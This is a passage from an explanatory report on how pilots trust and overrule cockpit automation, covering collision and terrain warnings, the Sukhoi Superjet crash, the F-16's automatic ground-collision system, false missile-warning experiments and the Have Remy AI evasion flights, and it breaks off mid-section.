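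This gives them a direct way to reduce nuisance advisories, which TCAS engineers could do only by adjusting individual rules. The calculation also includes how quickly pilots respond. If the model assumes slow responses, the system will tend to alert earlier, when more of the alerts are needless, and needless alerts may make pilots respond even more slowly. No choice of penalties removes that conflict. Pilots also don't see any of these probabilities. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, uses the same kinds of spoken instructions and displays as TCAS, so crews have no more evidence than before for judging a particular climb advisory.

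### Letting the autopilot follow the advisory

With traditional equipment, a pilot who receives a resolution advisory disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus introduced a function, initially on the A380 in 2009, that lets the autopilot, if already engaged, fly the manoeuvre. The pilots monitor it and can disconnect the autopilot at any time. Like automatic dive recovery in some fighters, the function acts unless the person cancels it. A news article, *risks from in flight pilot error persist*, reported that a manufacturer adopted such technology partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly.

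Automatic execution deals well with the most common failure in the European data, in which pilots respond in the right direction but late or weakly. An autopilot avoids the five seconds a pilot can take to recover from surprise, and it flies the vertical speed that the advisory requires. At Überlingen, however, in the same second that TCAS advised a climb, the Tupolev's pilot disconnected the autopilot's pitch channel to follow the controller, so an automatic function could not have flown it.

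Pritchett and Fleming found that automatic execution increased the share of runs with full compliance, but greatly reduced the percentage of time in compliance when the advisory was a "crossing climb". A crossing climb sends an aircraft up through the altitude of the one it is trying to avoid. It can be the safest course if the other aircraft is descending fast, but to the pilot it looks like flying into the threat. Pilots may have taken over from the automation in those runs, which would be a natural reaction because this advice was the hardest to believe from the cockpit.

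## Ground-collision warnings and the automatic pull-up

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they do not know how close it is. Investigators call this controlled flight into terrain. It is in one way a simpler danger than a mid-air collision, because the ground does not move and the right response does not depend on another crew. Airliners carry a computer that warns the pilots and leaves the climb to them, while some fighters have software that takes control and pulls up by itself. In 2012, the captain of a Sukhoi airliner in Indonesia switched off a correct warning, and the aircraft hit a mountain 28 seconds later. The automatic pull-up entered service on the American F-16 in 2014 and has a much better record, partly because it acts so late that pilots have little reason to disagree with it.

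### Checking the flight path against a map

A terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) makes two kinds of check. The older kind relies mainly on a radio altimeter, which measures the height directly below the aircraft. It triggers an alert if, for example, the aircraft sinks too fast or the ground beneath rises too quickly. This check needs no map, but it gives little warning of a cliff straight ahead. The newer kind projects the flight path up to two minutes ahead and compares it with a database of terrain elevations.

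The National Transportation Safety Committee's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012), the official Indonesian account of the Sukhoi accident, describes how that aircraft's unit did this. In straight flight, it searched a narrow strip that widened by 1.5 degrees on each side, to avoid needless alerts about mountains beside the route. In a turn, it searched all the ground under the projected turn, up to 90 degrees from the current track. It also calculated how steeply the aircraft could climb at its present weight, flap setting and air temperature. If the path ran into terrain, a voice called "terrain ahead, pull up". If even a full climb would not clear the terrain, the call changed to "avoid terrain", meaning the crew might also have to turn.

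Such a system can be wrong if the database or the aircraft's calculated position is wrong. Under the manual, pilots had to switch off the forward-looking function at airports already known to produce false alerts. They could also switch it off if they had concerns about its reliability, and then contact the manufacturer. But they had to act immediately on a red warning.

### The flight into Mount Salak

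On 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet took off from Halim airport in Jakarta with 45 people on board, to show the new airliner to potential customers. The captain was a test pilot with more than 10,000 flying hours, and a customer's representative sat in the cockpit. The flight plan specified 10,000 feet. To lose height for the landing, the crew asked the controller for permission to descend to 6,000 feet and then to fly a full circle to the right. But the published minimum altitude was 6,900 feet in that area and 13,200 feet farther out.

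The controller approved both requests. He was handling 13 other aircraft, and his screen showed the Sukhoi as a military jet, which he thought was entitled to fly that low over a training area. His radar system could have warned him about low aircraft near high ground, but nobody had entered the terrain data for the area around Mount Salak.

During the circle, the captain showed his guest the terrain display. The aircraft was pointing north-east, towards flat land and the sea, so no mountains were in view. The captain said there was no problem with terrain at that moment, the guest agreed that it was flat, and they went on to discuss fuel consumption. Meanwhile the aircraft reached 174 degrees, the last heading the captain had selected, and the autopilot stopped the turn. The aircraft then flew almost due south towards the mountain. Cloud probably hid it, and the pilots seem to have believed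 they were still circling.

| Seconds from first warning | Event |
|---|---|
| −124 | Captain demonstrates the terrain display on a heading of 070 degrees |
| −55 | Aircraft stops turning at 174 degrees |
| −4 | Captain selects a new heading and the aircraft starts to turn right |
| 0 | "Terrain ahead, pull up" |
| 2 to 8 | "Avoid terrain", six times |
| 3 | Copilot asks, "What is that?" |
| 10 | Captain switches off the forward-looking warnings and says, "may be ... data base" |
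| 24 | Last moment at which a climb could have cleared the ridge |
| 31 | "Gear not down"; captain briefly raises the nose, which disconnects the autopilot |
| 38 | Impact at about 6,000 feet |

Russian test pilots later replayed the flight in a simulator loaded with the same terrain database. The warnings were correct, and the proper escape manoeuvre would have worked if the crew had begun it within 24 seconds of the first one. The captain still had 14 of those seconds left when he switched off the function, but doing so also removed the terrain picture from both pilots' navigation displays. In the simulator, those displays had changed automatically to the terrain view and showed a solid red area one to three nautical miles away.

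The older checks stayed on after the captain used the switch, but they could hardly help, because the ridge rose at about 85 degrees and the ground below showed little sign of it. The "gear not down" call came from a separate system that reacts when the aircraft is close to the ground with its wheels up. The call was in effect another terrain warning, but it came seven seconds too late for an escape.

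### Was the disbelief reasonable?

The captain had some grounds for doubt. Databases can contain errors, as the manual stated. He had just looked at a display that showed flat ground, and his guest had confirmed it. He had also supervised the certification tests of the Sukhoi's terrain warning system and taken part in nine of the flights. Someone who knows how a system can fail may more readily think of a failure when an unexpected warning sounds, although nothing on the voice recording confirms that this happened in this case.

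The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. Suppose the captain thought there was a 1 in 500 chance of high ground ahead, and that the system gave a false alert on 1 in 50 comparable stretches of flight and never missed a mountain. The warning should then have raised his estimate to about 9%, so he could reasonably have judged that the database was probably wrong. He should still have climbed. A needless climb would have taken a few minutes and perhaps embarrassed him in front of a customer. If a crash is a thousand times as bad as that, a chance of about 0.1% is enough to justify climbing, and 9% is about ninety times higher.

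His evidence for flat ground was also weaker than it probably seemed to him. It came from the database he now suspected, and it concerned a direction more than 100 degrees away from the one he was flying in when the warning sounded. The guest may only have been commenting on the display, though the investigators thought the captain might have given the remark weight because the guest was Indonesian. The captain could not see the ground to check. The chart on board lacked terrain contours, but it gave the mountain's height.

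A database error would be a legitimate reason to overrule the machine, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, but the captain had no sign of one at that location. He had only thought of a fault that would explain the warning if the ground was flat.

Switching the function off was worse than ignoring it, because a pilot who ignores a warning can still act on it after the tenth repetition, or after seeing a red patch keep getting closer. The captain switched it off ten seconds after the first alert. Sukhoi later gave all its test pilots refresher training in responding to terrain warnings.

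### An automatic pull-up for the F-16

Warnings also have a weakness in fighters, because a hard turn can drain the blood from a pilot's head and leave him unconscious, unable to respond to a voice telling him to pull up. Other pilots become disoriented, or concentrate so hard on a target that they stop watching their height. Controlled flight into terrain accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory article *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

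The laboratory, usually known as AFRL, developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) with NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Work had begun by 1983 and met fierce resistance from pilots, as ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) recounts. The system works in five steps:

1. The computer takes the aircraft's position from GPS and calculates the path it would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, five times the normal load, from where it is now.
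2. It scans a digital terrain map around the aircraft's present and projected position and compares the elevations with that recovery path.
3. It repeats the calculation continuously. While the recovery path clears the ground with time to spare, it leaves the pilot alone.
4. When only about 1.5 seconds remain in which a recovery could still begin, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up.
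5. When the aircraft is clear of the ground, it returns control to the pilot.

Auto-GCAS differs from a terrain warning mainly in the path it checks. TAWS checks the path the aircraft is on and allows time for the crew to react, whereas Auto-GCAS checks the escape path and acts only when that path is about to become unavailable. A fighter can therefore dive steeply at a hillside without triggering Auto-GCAS, as long as it can still pull out.

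### What the late start costs in height

A simple calculation shows how little room this leaves. An aircraft at speed *V* in a dive at angle *γ*, pulling *n* g with its wings level, loses a height of roughly

*V*²(1 − cos *γ*) / [(*n* − 1)*g*]

before it is flying level. Starting the pull-up *t* seconds before the last possible moment adds *Vt* sin *γ* to the height at which it must begin, and the same amount to the clearance at the bottom. For a jet at 450 knots pulling 5 g over flat ground, the figures are:

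| Pull-up starts | 30° dive: height at start | 30° dive: lowest point | 5° dive: height at start | 5° dive: lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the last possible moment | 600 feet | 0 | 17 feet | 0 |
| 1.5 seconds earlier | 1,170 feet | 570 feet | 115 feet | 100 feet |
| 5 seconds earlier | 2,500 feet | 1,900 feet | 350 feet | 330 feet |

These figures leave out the time needed to roll level and build up to 5 g, but they show that a margin fixed in seconds gives much more height in a steep dive than in a shallow one. In the 5-degree case, a 100-foot error in the terrain map would use up the whole margin. In the 30-degree case, the system starts to pull up about three seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground.

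If a pilot needs five seconds to hear the warning, understand it and respond, the warning must sound at 2,500 feet, as the five-second row shows. A pilot attacking a ground target may still be diving on purpose at that height, which is why needless alerts are such a problem for warnings.

A hypothetical example shows the advantage of waiting. Suppose the pilot is unconscious or disoriented in 10 of 10,000 steep dives, and one alert pilot in ten is still diving five seconds before the last possible moment to pull up. An automatic pull-up at that point would rescue the 10 pilots in trouble and interrupt 999 alert ones, so about 1% of its activations would be necessary. If only one alert pilot in 10,000 is still diving when 1.5 seconds remain, an automatic pull-up then would rescue the same 10 and interrupt one alert pilot, so about 91% of its activations would be necessary. The terrain map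 and the prediction are equally accurate in both cases, but a competent pilot would almost certainly have pulled up by the later point, so a continued dive is strong evidence that something is wrong with the pilot.

The timing therefore removes most of the disagreement between pilot and system. It works because the ground does not move and waiting loses only height, which is not true of an approaching missile. It also works better in a fighter than in an airliner, which cannot pull up nearly as hard. The Sukhoi's last chance to avoid the crash came 14 seconds before impact. An automatic climb at that moment would still have given its crew 24 seconds to act first. It would also have needed the forward-looking function, which the captain had switched off 14 seconds earlier.

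### Designing against the nuisance

In combat, a pull-up that the pilot considers needless can spoil an attack or expose the aircraft to fire. The developers therefore ranked their aims, which *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists in order as doing no harm to the pilot or aircraft, not impeding the mission, and avoiding collision with the ground. Ranking the system's purpose last makes sense because pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, and it prevents no crashes when it is off. A more cautious version might prevent every crash of this kind instead of 98%, but if one pilot in twenty turned it off because it was a nuisance, it would prevent only 95%.

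To find out what counts as too early, the developers had test pilots fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The tests measured the time left to avoid the ground, whereas earlier attempts had defined a nuisance by height above it. They produced the 1.5-second figure, which engineers call the nuisance budget. This is the time between when a pull-up stops seeming needless and when the hardest possible recovery would only just clear the ground. Lyons and colleagues report that an acceptable recovery must also be aggressive, using much of what the aircraft can do. A gentle pull-up would have to start earlier, which would annoy the pilot.

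The system recovers the aircraft the way pilots learn to, by rolling level and pulling hard. This makes the manoeuvre easier to accept than the AI agent's negative-g turn away from a simulated missile, which pilots did not recognise.

Pilots can also see the pull-up coming. When the system predicts a possible collision, two arrowheads, called chevrons, appear at the left and right edges of the head-up display. They move inwards and meet at the moment the system takes control. Test pilots working on systems under development generally wanted the chevrons off by default, because pilots could use them to judge how low they can go, while those testing systems for operational use generally wanted them on. Some pilots argued that the chevrons give pilots the chance to recover the aircraft themselves first.

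### Studies of pilots' trust

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues, 2014) examines how test pilots came to accept Auto-GCAS, a system that takes the controls away from them. Researchers from AFRL, NASA and California State University studied 14 men and one woman, aged 28 to 65, who had all flown with the system. The pilots filled in an online questionnaire and gave interviews of up to an hour. The researchers also watched test missions and attended pilots' conferences, meals and social events. Lyons and colleagues report interviews with 15 test pilots from the same project, so the two papers very probably describe the same people and should not count as independent confirmation.

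These pilots cared most that the system avoided needless activations. They said that it did not pull up sooner than they would have themselves. The chevrons, the familiar manoeuvre and the reliability they had seen in flight tests also increased their trust. So did their good opinion of the engineers, which led some to trust the system before they had flown with it.

Eleven of the pilots marked on a graph how much they had trusted the system at first and how much they trusted it now, compared with what they thought it could do. Most started with much less trust than the system deserved and ended with only slightly less. Hobbs and Li, by contrast, say that people usually start by assuming that automation is perfect. Test pilots learn to be suspicious of new equipment, which may explain the difference. They were also recalling their earlier trust after the system had succeeded, so they may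 have remembered the change as neater than it was.

Most of the 15 said they would accept a system at level 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, where the computer does the whole job and then informs the person. This is striking because they are trained to rely on themselves. However, they had helped develop the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the results too favourable.

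In the interviews, some pilots said that Auto-GCAS would be good for their colleagues but that they would not need it themselves. Some people in the Air Force believed that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak", which made it harder to get money for the system. There were also rumours that it had failed on an aircraft that crashed, but that aircraft did not have it.

Evidence from ordinary squadrons covers more pilots in less depth. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* analysed a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots about their acceptance of the system, estimating how several attitudes were related. The researchers collected the data shortly after the system entered service, when few of these pilots can have had a real rescue to judge it by. The survey therefore measures expectations and provides little evidence of how pilots use the switch. Wright-Patterson Air Force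 Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* announced a more suitable design, a four-year field study that would follow operational pilots' trust as it developed.

Trust of this kind may be fragile. Hobbs and Li cite a pilot who expected that pilots would probably turn the system off if it made one mistake. Pilots can refuse an automatic pull-up mainly by turning the system off in advance. In the 30-degree dive above, a pilot would have about three seconds to recognise a pull-up, judge it wrong and stop it before the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground.

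### The count of pilots saved

In 2023, AFRL researchers Hobbs and Li credited Auto-GCAS with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s, the latest dated count from an Air Force source. Lockheed Martin's undated page *Auto GCAS* gives the same figures. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014 and was presumably written before the most recent rescue.

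One of these pilots was a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness during a manoeuvre in May 2016. He could not have responded to a warning, but the system rolled his F-16 upright and pulled it out of the dive. He met the engineers and test pilots a few months later, as Thuloweit describes in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

The late activation also makes these rescues more credible than most claims of averted accidents. A crew that pulls up after an early warning might have noticed the ground anyway, but very few pilots could still save themselves when Auto-GCAS takes over with 1.5 seconds to spare. Some cases still need careful investigation. Verger, writing in Popular Science, mentions two activations in 2020, in January and July. When the July case first became public, it was not yet clear whether the software had saved the pilot.

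The often repeated figure of 98% is the share of past crashes that engineers designed the system to prevent, so it does not measure how often the system has worked in service. To measure that, one would need to know how many aircraft crashed with Auto-GCAS switched on and how often it pulled up when the pilot saw no need. The published counts include neither number. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the test squadron was still checking fixes to problems found in the field. In May 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) described the F-16 version as still being expanded and upgraded. AFRL has fielded the system on the F-35 since 2019.

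The counts don't account for any effect the system has on how pilots fly. Three of the 15 test pilots said that having Auto-GCAS would change their flying, and one admitted that he was more comfortable flying lower with it. A pilot who flies lower because he expects the system to pull him up is more likely to need it. If it does pull him up, the Air Force will record a save, even if he would have stayed higher without Auto-GCAS and never needed one.

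## False missile warnings in an F-16 simulator

Auto-GCAS avoids most needless pull-ups by waiting until almost any alert pilot would already have pulled up. A missile warning sensor can't wait like that. *Optimisation of Flare and Chaff Programs* (Hovland, 2006), a Norwegian defence study, reports that a missile attack typically lasts 3 to 10 seconds, so a two-second delay may use up most of the time for a response. The sensor therefore has to warn on weaker evidence, and some of its warnings are false. In an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1990s, fighter pilots trusted the sensor less and reacted more slowly as false alarms became more frequent, and more missiles hit them. It is unclear whether reacting slowly was a mistake, because a warning that is usually false deserves some doubt.

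### The experiment

In *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation*, Cafarelli and Hansman (1998) had US Air Force F-16 pilots fly combat and non-combat missions in a high-fidelity F-16 simulator. The aircraft had a missile warning sensor with two levels of automation, and the experimenters tested three false alarm rates. They recorded how quickly the pilots reacted to an alert, how many missiles hit the aircraft, how much the pilots trusted the sensor and which level of automation they preferred. The Air Force office in charge of the Common Missile Warning System funded the study.

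As the false alarm rate rose, pilots trusted the sensor less and preferred the lower level of automation. They reacted more slowly on average, though this effect seemed to weaken at the higher rates, and the number of hits rose. In the scenarios tested, pilots survived more often with the higher level of automation. Even those who said they had little trust in the sensor preferred some automation to switching it off. Cafarelli and Hansman attributed this to the balance of benefits and drawbacks and to the extreme difficulty and danger of the task.

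The study's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that the false alarms caused the extra hits, because the experimenters set the false alarm rate themselves. Radar records of collision warnings, by contrast, only show how crews responded. It is less certain that the false alarms caused the hits by slowing the pilots down, because a pilot who has just evaded a missile that wasn't there may also have less speed and fewer decoys when a real one arrives.

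When false alarms were frequent, the pilots turned away from the higher level of automation, although it protected them better. This preference seems to conflict with their own survival. They may have misjudged the risk, or they may have accepted a slightly greater chance of being shot down in order to finish the mission. At a higher level of automation, the machine usually does more before the pilot can object, so each false alarm disrupts the flight more. A count of hits does not measure that disruption.

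### How often a warning is genuine

Suppose one minute in 1,000 contains a missile launch against the aircraft, and the sensor detects 95% of launches and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other minutes. In 100,000 minutes of flight, the sensor detects 95 of the 100 launches and gives 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 minutes. Of the 1,094 warnings, 95 are genuine, or about 9%.

Most warnings are false even though the sensor is right in about 99% of all minutes, since launches are rare and the minutes without one provide far more chances for error. A warning is still very informative, because it raises the chance of a launch from 0.1% to 9%.

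A pilot should evade if

*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

where *p* is the chance that the warning is genuine, *d* is how much evading reduces the chance of a hit, *H* is the cost of being hit and *C* is the cost of a needless manoeuvre. If the missile always hits a pilot who does nothing and always misses one who evades, *d* is 1, and evading is right when a hit costs more than about 10.5 times as much as a needless manoeuvre. Real missiles and evasions are less dependable. If evading cuts the chance of a hit from 60% to 20%, *d* is 0.4 and the threshold rises to about 26. Few people would value an aircraft and its pilot at less than 26 hard turns, so on these figures the pilot should nearly always evade, although the warning is false ten times out of eleven.

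The same sensor can be set to warn more or less readily. Using the signal detection model from the first section, and keeping the sensor's ability to tell a launch from background noise unchanged, three settings would give these results:

| Sensor setting | Launches detected | False alarms in two hours | Warnings that are genuine | Evade if a hit costs more than (*d* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 81% | 0.12 | 45% | 1.2 needless manoeuvres |
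| Middle | 95% | 1.2 | 9% | 10.5 |
| Sensitive | 99.6% | 12 | 1% | 100 |

Designers usually choose a sensitive setting because they assume a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. This choice is sound if pilots respond equally well to every warning, but the MIT pilots did not.

The type of sensor also affects the choice. According to EMSOPEDIA, an online reference work on electronic warfare, ultraviolet sensors detect a missile against an almost empty background. Infrared sensors can detect it from much farther away, but against a complex background, so they produce many more false alarms. An infrared warning therefore gives the pilot more time to respond but is less likely to be true.

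The share of a sensor's warnings that are genuine depends on where the aircraft is. With the middle setting, about 66% of warnings would be genuine over a battlefield where one minute in 50 contains a launch. On a training flight where one minute in a million contains a launch, about one warning in 10,500 would be genuine. The tone in the headset is the same on both flights, so a pilot who learned in training that it was almost always false could be killed by dismissing it in combat.

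### What a needless evasion costs

A hard turn uses up speed. A fighter that slows from 450 to 300 knots loses as much energy as if it had given up about 5,000 feet of altitude. It also can't turn as hard, because the maximum lift a wing can produce is proportional to the square of its speed. A wing that can produce 9 g at 450 knots can produce only 4 g at 300. Until the pilot regains that speed, a real missile is harder to evade.

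The pilot may also drop bombs or fuel tanks to turn harder, or miss the chance to attack, and then someone has to fly back to the target another day. A sudden break separates the aircraft from the wingman watching the sky behind it, and can also bring the two dangerously close. At night, flares show everyone nearby where the aircraft is.

Aircraft carry a limited supply of decoys, typically 2 to 10 dispensers with 15 to 30 cartridges each, according to Hovland. His mathematical model of a mission treats false alarms and real attacks as two random processes that use up the same supply. Once the supply is gone, the crew has to face any further attack without flares. A larger salvo normally decoys a missile more effectively, but it also empties the dispensers sooner.

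A simplified version of his model, with invented figures, shows how much this can matter. An aircraft carries 60 flares and releases a salvo at every alarm. It survives 90% of attacks with a salvo of six flares, 85% with a salvo of three and 40% with no flares left. One real attack comes at a random moment in a two-hour mission.

| False alarms expected in the mission | Survival with six flares per alarm | Survival with three flares per alarm |
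|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 90% | 85% |
| 12 | 79% | 85% |

With 12 false alarms expected, a crew that releases six flares at a time will run out in about three missions out of four. Smaller salvos are better in that case, although they work less well against any single missile. Responding to the first false alarm does almost no harm, but responding to the tenth may use up the crew's last salvo. Hovland suggests using the model to adjust the warning system during the mission, so that it could become less sensitive as flares run low.

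### Cry wolf or sensible doubt

False alarms can lead people to ignore later warnings. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, a term they trace to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. One explanation is that false alarms weaken the habit of responding, so a pilot who has heard too many reacts slowly even when he would do better to act at once. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) focus on how much evidence a warning provides. Even a very sensitive detector with a strict threshold often gives mostly false warnings because the danger is so rare, and they see slow or missing responses as a result. On that account, the pilot may be giving the warning only as much weight as the evidence justifies.

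A pilot who doubts a warning can spend two seconds looking for a smoke trail before he turns. Suppose that looking first exposes half of all false alarms but lowers his chance of surviving a real missile by ten percentage points, and that a hit is as bad as 200 needless manoeuvres. At the middle setting in the first table, he should turn at once, because looking first would prevent about 500 needless manoeuvres in 100,000 minutes but lose 9.5 more aircraft, which is as bad as 1,900 needless manoeuvres. At the sensitive setting, he should look first, because this would prevent about 5,000 needless manoeuvres and lose 10 more aircraft, which is as bad as 2,000.

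A rational pilot would therefore react more slowly when false alarms became frequent, and more of the missiles fired at him would hit. Cafarelli and Hansman found this pattern, so the reaction times and hit counts can't show that the pilots were making a mistake.

But the rational explanation relies on a questionable assumption about how much worse a hit is than a needless turn. If losing the aircraft and possibly the pilot is 10,000 times as bad, looking first is wrong at all three settings. A factor as low as 200 is believable for a pilot down to his last flares near enemy fighters, but hardly for one with full dispensers and nobody else in sight. Sensible doubt could explain why the MIT pilots slowed down, but it might not explain how much they slowed down.

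Two of the other results fit fairly well with the idea that pilots doubted the warnings sensibly. First, the effect on reaction time seemed to weaken at the higher false alarm rates. In the first table, the share of genuine warnings drops by 36 percentage points between the strict and middle settings, but by only 8 between the middle and sensitive ones. Reaction times that followed this share would level off in the same way. This is weak evidence, because they would also level off if pilots had already become as careless as they dared. The pilots' reluctance to switch the sensor off is stronger evidence. Pilots who had stopped listening to it would have had little reason to keep it on, but pilots with sensible doubts would have had a good one, since even at the sensitive setting a warning raises the probability of a launch about tenfold.

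In *dual-task* experiments, people respond to alerts while doing something else. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) tested student pilots who received alerts about nearby traffic during a flying task. As false alerts became more frequent, the students complied with alerts less but performed the flying task better. They may have stopped wasting attention on doubtful alerts. They may also have spent less time searching for traffic themselves, because a system that warns readily seldom misses anything. A missile sensor at the strict setting misses a launch in about one of every 5,300 minutes without a warning, compared with about one in 250,000 at the sensitive setting. A pilot can reasonably comply less with the sensitive sensor's warnings and rely more on its silence.

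Wickens and Colcombe also cite 1985 work by Sorkin and Woods, which found that a person with an automated aid may do better than the person alone only if the false alarm rate is fairly low. The best false alarm rate is hard to judge because the benefit of a sensitive setting depends on what else the pilot has to do and whether he still reacts in time to warnings.

An experiment could test whether pilots respond slowly because false alarms have weakened their habit of responding or because they sensibly doubt the warnings. It would keep the number of false alarms fixed and vary the number of real launches. If pilots are weighing evidence, more launches should make them react faster, because a larger share of the warnings is genuine. Extra launches should help much less if each false alarm weakens the habit. Another test would be to tell pilots that mechanics have repaired the sensor. Pilots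 who believe this and are weighing evidence should speed up at once, while a weakened habit would take time to recover.

Outside a simulator, even a careful pilot would struggle to learn how far to trust his sensor. If he turns, releases flares and sees no missile, the warning may have been false, or the flares may have worked. The two cases can look identical at night or after the missile's motor has burned out. He may therefore count some correct warnings as false alarms and trust the sensor less than he should.

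### How far the result carries over

Cafarelli and Hansman tested pilots in a realistic cockpit, which most laboratory research on false alarms does not do. Their results are hard to apply to real missions mainly because an experimenter who wants to count missile hits has to launch far more missiles per hour than most real flights encounter. A larger share of warnings will therefore be genuine in the simulator than with the same sensor in service, so false alarms might slow pilots even more on real missions. Fear could have the opposite effect, since a pilot who may die has a strong reason to turn before considering whether the warning is genuine. The study cannot show which effect is stronger.

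The trade magazine Aerospace Manufacturing and Design described an upgrade for the F-16 and the A-10 ground-attack aircraft, developed at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, that links the radar warning receiver, missile warning system, jamming pod and decoy dispenser. Pilots previously had to monitor and operate each one separately. The new controller can release decoys without the pilot, so a pilot's hesitation no longer delays the flares, although it can still delay the evasive turn. A false alarm then uses up flares before the pilot can question the warning.

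Requiring a second sensor to confirm each warning would reduce false warnings. If two sensors with the middle setting made independent errors, about 90% of the warnings on which they agreed would be genuine, compared with 9% for one sensor alone. But together they would confirm only about 90% of launches, so requiring agreement would double the share of missiles that arrive without a warning. False warnings would also fall by less if both sensors misidentified the same fire on the ground as a rocket motor.

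No newer public experiment seems to repeat the MIT study with fighter pilots and modern missile warnings. Public test reports tend to focus on the equipment. For example, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, described a test from a tower in which engineers simulated an infrared missile to see whether a jammer could keep tracking it among flares. Air forces may well have studied their pilots' responses too, but they have good reason to keep the results secret, since an enemy could exploit knowing how often pilots ignore a warning.

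## An AI that evades missiles by itself: the Have Remy flights

The decoy controller from Georgia Tech leaves the evasive turn to the pilot. In the Have Remy project, flown in autumn 2025 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, AI agents steered a modified F-16 away from a simulated missile while the test crew watched. Some of the manoeuvres looked odd to a fighter pilot, but he could see this only once the aircraft was already flying them. A crew can cancel such a manoeuvre but has only seconds to find a good reason to do so.

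### Why evasion is a hard choice

Many guided missiles use some form of proportional navigation, which means they turn in proportion to how fast their line of sight to the aircraft rotates. If the line does not rotate while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course and the missile flies straight. When the aircraft turns, the line starts to rotate. The closer the missile is, the faster the same turn rotates the line, and the more sharply the missile has to correct. *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (Niu, Zhou and Xiong, 2025) bases its method on this effect of distance.

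A turn can therefore come too early to matter, but it can also come too late, because the aircraft takes time to move off its old path. At a sideways acceleration of 5 g, it is about 6 metres off that path after half a second, 25 metres after one second and 100 metres after two.

Timing a turn is harder because a pilot who loses speed in an early turn may not have enough for a later one. The missile also slows down once its motor burns out, so at long range it may be better simply to fly away from it. Shinar and Tabak (1992), in *New Results in Optimal Missile Avoidance Analysis*, studied a model that allowed both outrunning the missile and dodging it at the end. They found three regions, each with a different best strategy that was a compromise between principles of good evasion.

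A fighter can turn in a tighter circle than a missile, which can help it escape. A missile that pulls 40 g at 1,000 metres per second needs a circle with a radius of about 2.5 kilometres, while a fighter pulling 9 g at a quarter of that speed needs only 0.7 kilometres. But this helps only if the fighter turns at the right moment and in the right direction relative to the missile, and the pilot may not know where the missile is. According to *BVR Gym* (2024), a simulation environment for air combat beyond visual range, a missile at long range is usually too small for the aircraft's radar to detect. The pilot may know only that there was a flash at the aircraft that fired it.

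Niu and colleagues trained software that let a simulated F-16 escape about 81% of missiles first detected 5 to 15 kilometres away. The missiles were mathematical models, and nobody can check that rate by firing real ones at a crewed aircraft.

### From simulator to cockpit

Have Remy brought together students of the US Air Force Test Pilot School and engineers from Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's research arm. Defense One explains that they named it after the rat in *Ratatouille*, who cooks by controlling a man's movements. The agents were programs that received data about the aircraft and the simulated missile and moved the flight controls.

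According to Aerospace America, the engineers first developed dozens of agents and put them through simplified simulations, randomly changing the conditions from run to run. This keeps an agent from tuning itself to one simulated version of the aircraft, which may differ from the real one. The engineers hope that the real aircraft falls within the range of variations. The best agents moved on to medium-fidelity and then high-fidelity simulators. At the last stage, students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to experience in flight.

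At least five agents flew the X-62A, an F-16 the Air Force modified so that software can fly it, over about half a dozen flights. The students loaded the agents onto a tablet and connected it to the aircraft. A crew of two took off by hand, selected a scenario and an agent once airborne, and pressed "go" on the tablet. The agent then tried to evade a simulated missile. The crew took over again when the agent escaped, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded a safety limit. Then they landed or set up another run.

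Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026), the statement that made the project public on 23 February, reports billions of simulated training missions and more than 100 test points in the air. Engineers recreated in simulation what the agents had done in flight, corrected the agents and sent updates to the aircraft within hours.

The team wanted to know whether behaviour learned in simulation carries over to a real aircraft. Three participants told Aerospace America that it did, but all had worked on the project, one of them for Lockheed Martin, so their claim needs independent confirmation. The aircraft, the air and the g forces were real, but a computer simulated the missile in flight, as in training, so the flights could not have revealed errors in the engineers' model of the missile.

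New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* points out that engineers normally use simulated inputs at this stage so they can isolate one problem at a time. In a later series called HAVE HEAT, which ended in April 2026, the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to make 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet trainer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that the agent also locked onto the target itself, a task that human operators had done in the 2024 dogfight tests. HAVE HEAT is good evidence that an agent can fly on noisy real data. However, a T-38 is much easier to track than an incoming missile, and the agent was chasing the jet rather than evading it.

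### The unfamiliar left turn

The agents usually did what the crews expected, such as rolling the aircraft upside down and pulling, or flying a weave. One exception was the left turn that began with a bank to the right. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, told Aerospace America that the crew floated out of their seats in a "big outside turn" that ended in a dive.

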